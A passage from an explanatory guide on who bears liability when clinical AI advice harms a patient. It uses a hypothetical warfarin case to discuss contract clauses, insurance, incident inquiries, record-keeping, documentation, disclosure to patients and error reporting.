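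The hospital also has to name a person for each of its duties, so that a particular person is responsible for tasks such as switching off a faulty function. The AMA and the consulting firm Manatt Health have produced an eight-step toolkit for this. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*, the toolkit starts with making executives accountable and goes on to setting policies, evaluating vendors and continuing oversight. In a small clinic, one person may have several duties but should still know which ones.

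Doctors should not accept a duty without the means to carry it out. If the contract makes the doctor responsible for checking the date, the screen has to show it, and the doctor also needs the other conditions for meaningful approval, such as enough time and the freedom to refuse. If the hospital can't provide these, it should take back the duty or stop using the tool for that decision.

### Indemnity clauses to refuse

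A developer can use its contract to undo a fair division of duties. Suppose the hospital agrees to indemnify the developer against every claim from using the tool in patient care. If the developer hides the date and the patient wins a case against it, the hospital has to repay the developer for the developer's own mistake. US courts tend to read such clauses narrowly, but they often enforce clear ones between businesses, so a hospital shouldn't rely on a court to release it from one.

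A cap on liability can have nearly the same effect. Suppose the hospital pays $100,000 a year for the tool, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. A patient wins $1.5 million, and the developer was 60 percent responsible, so its share is $900,000. If the patient collects the whole award from the hospital, the hospital can recover only $100,000 from the developer and must pay the other $800,000 of the developer's share itself.

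| Clause to refuse | Effect in the warfarin case | What to ask for instead |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital or doctor covers all claims from use of the tool | They pay for a date that the developer hid | Each party covers claims caused by its own failures |
| One year's fees as the limit on the developer's liability | The hospital pays most of the developer's share | No cap for injuries to patients, or one that matches the developer's insurance |
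| The doctor must verify every output | The developer blames the doctor for data nobody could check | A duty to check only what the screen makes checkable |
| The developer may change the model without notice | The hospital's tests no longer apply to the tool in use | Notice before each change and a right to delay it |
| The hospital may not discuss faults with outsiders | Other hospitals keep using a tool that hides dates | Freedom to tell regulators, patients and other customers |

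The clause should also name the less obvious losses it covers. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* recommends explicitly addressing claims of algorithmic bias, which could arise if a tool works worse for one group of patients. The law firm warns that developers may resist a broad indemnity, especially if they use data to improve their models for other clients. A hospital could offer to withhold its patients' data from such use in return for better terms, or refuse to share the data unless it gets those terms.

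Individual doctors have less bargaining power. A doctor who signs up for a tool online usually has to accept the standard terms. An employed doctor may never see the hospital's contract, even though it affects who will pay if something goes wrong. Employed doctors should ask the hospital to confirm in writing that it will cover claims against those who follow its procedure for the tool. If it refuses, they should find out whether their own insurer covers claims arising from AI advice before they rely on the tool.

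### Insurance, and Doctronic's cover in Utah

A start-up can promise an indemnity for every patient who is harmed and still lack the money to pay, which is why the AMA wants the law to require developers to carry insurance.

Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance. Anderson told Tanner that this might signal that more technology companies will accept some shared liability, especially for systems that act partly on their own. This is encouraging because an insurer has apparently agreed to risk its own money. But one policy for one company's renewals is little evidence of what insurers would charge to cover difficult diagnoses or dose changes. Neither Anderson nor Tanner gives the policy's limits or exclusions, which an injured patient's compensation would depend on.

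A hospital that is offered this kind of reassurance should ask for the policy itself and check a few points:

- It covers physical injury to patients. Some technology policies cover only financial losses.
- It covers advice that the model produces without a clinician, if the tool ever works that way.
- It covers the tool's actual use at the hospital, including any use outside the developer's instructions that the hospital permits.
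- It still pays if the patient sues after the developer has closed or changed insurer.

An insurance policy's total limit matters as much as its limit per claim. A careless doctor usually harms one patient at a time, but a faulty update can affect every hospital that installs it. Suppose a developer's policy pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million in total each year. An update hides the dates of clotting results, and 20 patients bleed, with average damages of $400,000. Each claim is within the individual limit, but together they come to $8 million, so $5 million is uninsured. The hospital should compare the total limit with the number of patients the tool could harm before anyone noticed the fault, including patients at the developer's other customers.

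## Tracing a wrong answer after harm

The patient who bled on warfarin, the hospital, the insurer that has to pay and perhaps a medical board will want to know why the dose was wrong. They can find out only if someone kept what the model received, what it answered and what the doctor saw. Some of this evidence may soon be lost, because the developer can replace the model at any time and the patient's record may contain the new dose but not the advice behind it.

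### How to run the inquiry

Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026), in *After harm involving AI*, argue that investigators should follow the patient's care from start to finish and work out how the doctor, the software and the clinic functioned together before anyone assigns responsibility. They don't expect investigators to trace every calculation inside a model, because investigators can usually explain a doctor's decision without knowing everything the doctor thought.

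Their approach builds on the London Protocol, a 2004 method for analysing medical incidents, with a new edition in 2024. *From Blame to Learning* describes it as looking past individual blame to the conditions that made the error likely. But according to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, hospital investigators often stop once they have found a human error. In the warfarin case, they would conclude that the doctor didn't check the date, and the hospital would email its staff a reminder to check dates.

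A fuller inquiry could go in this order:

1. The hospital treats the patient, switches off the faulty function and asks the developer to preserve the version of the model that gave the advice.
2. Investigators collect the records and arrange them by time, from the blood test to the bleed.
3. They compare each item with its original source. This shows where the first error came in and where someone could have caught it later.
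4. They give the same version of the model the same input again, then repeat this with the suspected error corrected.
5. They interview the doctor, the patient and the staff who set up the tool.
6. They judge what each party did against the duties it had accepted.

The fourth step needs several runs because a model's answers vary. Suppose the model recommends a higher dose in 19 of 20 runs with the old clotting result and in none of 20 with the current one. The old result then almost certainly led to the advice. If the model recommends a higher dose in about half the runs with either result, the fault is probably in the model. Asking the model why it made the mistake can't replace these runs, because it will write a new explanation that may be unrelated to how it produced the original answer.

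### Records to keep

| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The question as the doctor typed it | Whether the doctor asked about the dose or only about a drug interaction |
| The patient data the model received | Whether the latest clotting result was there, with its date |
| The passages the tool retrieved | Whether it found the right result and the right dosing protocol |
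| The full answer | Whether the advice followed from the data |
| The version of the model and its settings | Whether a recent update changed the advice |
| What the screen showed | Whether the doctor could see the date |
| What the doctor changed, and why | Whether the doctor checked the advice or just accepted it |

The software should save an image of the screen the doctor saw, or enough detail to rebuild it, because the hospital may have hidden part of the answer.

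Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, propose a similar list for incident reports. They add the tool's intended use, how uncertain its answer was, what happened next, how serious the harm was and whether the same thing had happened before. The tool's version matters because developers update their products often. The paper cites an analysis in which 44.9 percent of radiology AI devices on the US market had received software updates.

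The EU's AI Act will require some of these records. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) lists the duties for a high-risk system that reads prostate scans. The developer must make the system log events automatically, and both developer and hospital must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is too short for an inquiry into a negligence claim, since patients in England, for example, usually have three years to sue. The EU has also delayed these duties, so for now a hospital should write a longer period into its contract and keep its own copy of the logs.

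### Where the error came in

Some researchers classify errors by what is wrong with the model's text. *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* separates problems with the input from problems with the output. It reports 45 errors in a chatbot's answers to 27 medical questions, 42 percent of them omissions. An AI scribe, a program that writes up a visit from the conversation, made 66 errors in its notes on 11 simulated visits, and 83 percent were omissions. An investigator who looks only for false statements will therefore miss many errors.

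An inquiry into harm also has to cover what people did with the model's answer. Sebin and Karaman Sebin trace a fault from its origin through the model's output, the user's response and the resulting decision to the harm. They stress that a wrong answer may harm nobody, and that harm may still follow a right one if, for instance, a clinic can't provide the follow-up the model recommends. They cite the Kenyan safety study mentioned earlier, in which reviewers found harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 visits. Clinicians kept 67 of those recommendations, more than half, in their final notes.

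The table applies six categories to an invented set of findings in the warfarin case. The patient's target INR was 2 to 3:

| Where the error came in | What investigators find |
|---|---|
| Missing or old input | A colleague had copied a six-week-old INR of 1.6 into yesterday's note without its date |
| Retrieval | The tool used that note and missed the laboratory's INR of 2.6 from four days ago |
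| The model's reasoning | No clear error: a higher dose is a reasonable response to 1.6, and with 2.6 the model recommends no change |
| Display | The screen showed 1.6 without a date, because the hospital had switched dates off to save space |
| The doctor's review | The doctor did not open the laboratory report, which was one click away |
| Staffing and choice of tool | The hospital had never tested the tool on old results, and nobody acted on a pharmacist's complaint about one |

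Five of the six rows contain a failure, and correcting any one of them would probably have prevented the bleed. Each party's share of the blame therefore has to depend on what it had agreed to do and what it knew.

On these findings, the hospital is most responsible, because it hid the date and ignored a warning. The developer should have taken the result from the laboratory system instead of a note. The doctor is also partly responsible, but how much depends on whether it was reasonable to expect the doctor to open the report.

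If there had been no newer laboratory result, the tool would have retrieved the latest INR available, and the main failure would instead have been that nobody ordered another test.

### Would a careful doctor have caught it?

The test is whether a careful doctor with the same screen and the same amount of time would have noticed the error. Sebin and Karaman Sebin argue that clinicians need usable information about uncertainty, enough time to verify the advice and the authority to override it. If the hospital withheld any of these, that counts in the doctor's favour.

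Investigators should measure how much time the doctor had to review the answer, as well as how long the doctor took. A log may show that the doctor accepted the model's suggested dose after 12 seconds. That looks careless if the doctor had ten minutes, but much less so if the doctor had 40 more doses to approve before the clinic closed.

Anyone who knows that the patient bled will think the missing date was obvious. To reduce this hindsight effect, the hospital can rebuild the screen, mix the case in with ordinary ones, and give them all to 20 doctors who don't know what happened, with the same time limit the original doctor had. If 14 of the 20 open the laboratory report, the original doctor probably should have too. If only 3 do, the error was hard to catch in those conditions.

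A result of 3 out of 20 doctors is only a rough estimate, since the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 36 percent. A low share also doesn't show that the doctor was careful enough, because the planted-error trials suggest that many doctors check too little, and a court may expect more than usual practice. An expert still has to decide whether a careful doctor would open the report whenever a date is missing.

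### DxDirector-7B and its labelled steps

A model can make an inquiry easier by labelling who did what. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship*, trained a small model called DxDirector-7B to direct the whole diagnosis, with the doctor as its assistant. It starts from a patient's vague complaint and works through numbered questions. It labels each question "LLM" if it can answer from medical knowledge, or "Physician" if someone has to examine the patient, run a test or ask the patient something. The doctor enters the result and the model continues until it can give a diagnosis. Its final summary refers back to the numbered steps and attaches medical literature to the steps the model answered.

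On 1,500 real cases, DxDirector-7B reached the right diagnosis 63 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the best of the large commercial models, all of which are now old. DxDirector-7B asked for about three examinations or tests per case. GPT-4o played the doctor and answered each request from the case file.

Xu's team then tested whether the labels help establish who caused a misdiagnosis. They took 1,500 cases that all the models had diagnosed correctly and used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite randomly chosen steps so that those steps contradicted the original facts. The false steps could be the model's, the doctor's or both. GPT-4o read each altered case and decided whether the model, the doctor or both had caused the wrong diagnosis.

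The researchers scored GPT-4o's decisions by precision and recall. For errors by doctors, precision is the share of cases blamed on the doctor in which the false step really was the doctor's. Recall is the share of doctors' errors that GPT-4o correctly blamed on the doctor. With the other models, which don't clearly separate their own steps from the doctor's, the scores were:

| Party GPT-4o blamed | Precision | Recall |
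|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 60 to 62% | 78 to 81% |
| Model | 70 to 72% | 49 to 53% |

GPT-4o attributed errors to doctors too often. Its recall was 80 percent and its precision 61 percent, so for every 100 errors by doctors, it would correctly identify 80 but also attribute to doctors about 51 cases in which they were not solely at fault. With DxDirector-7B's labelled steps, precision and recall were higher for all three verdicts and about the same for doctors as for the model. The paper gives these scores only in a chart.

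The result makes sense, but the test made it easy for labels to help. Once GPT-4o had found the false step, it could see from the label who had written it. The right verdict was also known in advance, because it depended only on which step DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten. Real investigators don't know the right verdict in advance, and people may disagree about who was at fault even when they agree on the facts.

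GPT-4o was also a poor choice of judge because it was one of the models being compared. It had also converted the case reports into the numbered steps that DxDirector-7B learned to imitate, so that format may have been easier for it to process than the others. A better test would give real misdiagnoses to experienced investigators, with and without the labels, and measure how often they agree.

Labels can show who wrote a statement, which could protect a doctor from blame for something the model added, but not whether the doctor should have noticed that it was wrong. They also don't show omissions. If DxDirector-7B leaves out a crucial test, the diagnosis may be wrong even if every labelled step is correct. This is a real concern because, among equally accurate approaches, the model's training rewarded those that required less work from the doctor.

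The labels have no category for the hospital or the screen. Suppose a similar system were used in the warfarin case. It asks for the latest INR, and the doctor types in 1.6 from a screen that hides the date. The false value would appear in a "Physician" step. If the software fetched the same value, the error would presumably appear in an "LLM" step. Either way, investigators who relied on the labels would not learn that the hospital had switched off the date.

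### What doctors should write down

The US Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB, 2024) made human accountability one of six themes in its guidance on AI. Under the guidance, as quoted by TechTarget, doctors who choose to use AI "accept responsibility for responding appropriately to the AI's recommendations". Law360 reports that doctors must be able to explain why they followed or rejected the AI's advice, especially if the patient was harmed. The federation may revise its guidance once the working group announced in *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (FSMB, 2026) finishes its recommendations.

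Malpractice insurers want much the same. PICA advises doctors to record their independent assessment and how they evaluated and used the AI's recommendation. A South African article on malpractice insurance, Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, adds that the notes should include what the doctor did next. When a patient brings in a chatbot's advice, COPIC's *When Patients Bring AI into the Exam Room* recommends recording the discussion and the reasons for accepting or declining the advice, in neutral language such as "patient inquired about" rather than "patient insists".

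A useful note can be short. In the warfarin case, the doctor might have written: "Model advised higher dose, citing INR 1.6. Laboratory report shows that sample is six weeks old. Latest INR 2.6, taken four days ago. Advice declined, dose unchanged." A doctor can write "AI advice reviewed" without reading anything, so that phrase alone is almost useless as a note.

If the software keeps a log, a patient's lawyer may see the advice a doctor rejected, whether or not the doctor made a note. Doctors may worry that a note would help the lawyer, but without one there would be no record of why they rejected the advice. The software should save the question and answer automatically, so the doctor only has to add the reason. A hospital could require a written reason when the advice changes a treatment or when the doctor rejects a serious warning, but requiring one for every literature search would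 be unreasonable.

Investigators also have to know which words are the doctor's. TMLT's *Using AI medical scribes* raises the questions of how a record distinguishes a doctor's observations from AI text and whether automatic signatures are safe. If the software signs a note automatically, the signature is not evidence that the doctor read it.

### Telling the patient

*Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a 2026 review, found that patients were unsure whether the developer, the hospital or the clinician would be responsible for an AI error. They also wanted a way to object to an AI system's conclusions and have mistakes corrected. One patient called AI "just a tool" and said the doctor always has the responsibility to check.

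Doctors should talk with patients about their use of AI before any harm occurs. In The Doctors Company's *What Can Physicians Do to Safely Document the Use of AI?* (2026), an executive of the malpractice insurer argues that informed consent remains essential when doctors use AI, including for decision support. A patient who knows that software helped choose a dose can ask about the software if the dose causes harm.

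After the bleed, the doctor should tell the patient promptly that the dose was too high and that the advice behind it came from software using an old result. The doctor should also apologise, explain what treatment the patient needs now, and say who is investigating and when they will report. English law requires health care providers to tell patients about incidents that cause significant harm, including those involving AI. The doctor shouldn't wait for the inquiry to divide the blame before telling the patient. Nor should the doctor say that "the computer got it wrong", because that leaves out the people who chose, configured and checked the software.

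The patient can also help the inquiry. They may remember being told that their latest test result was low, or mentioning bruises that nobody wrote down. The hospital should give them the findings and let them correct any errors.

### Where to report the error

The doctor should first report the error within the hospital. The hospital should then tell the developer, so that other customers can check their own systems. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes health systems that have made reporting easier by adding a way to flag AI involvement and a central place to report problems.

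If the tool is a medical device, US doctors can also report the incident to the FDA through its MedWatch programme, and UK doctors can use the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme. In the EU, device law requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to the authorities, with deadlines that depend on severity. Shojaei and colleagues note that manufacturers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents, which the AI Act doesn't require. For example, a series of cases in which the tool used old clotting results and doctors caught the error in time could reveal the problem before any patient bleeds.

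A general chatbot may not count as a medical device, so an independent way to report errors is useful. ECRI, a patient safety non-profit, has expanded its free, confidential reporting network to cover errors and near misses with any AI tool used in patient care. Its staff investigate each report, share the findings with the person who sent it and can warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. A report to ECRI doesn't replace any report that the law requires.

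ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31 percent had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9 percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35 percent weren't sure whether they had seen a wrong output. The sample is too small to give a national rate, but official reports probably miss many errors if safety leaders can't tell whether they have seen one.

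Even a complete set of reports wouldn't give an error rate without a count of how often doctors used the tool. Suppose one hospital reports six old clotting results in 20,000 warfarin reviews and another reports four in 2,000. The second hospital's rate is almost seven times as high, even though it reported fewer incidents. Sebin and Karaman Sebin therefore want reports to include the amount of use where possible. A hospital whose software already logs every recommendation can easily supply that number.
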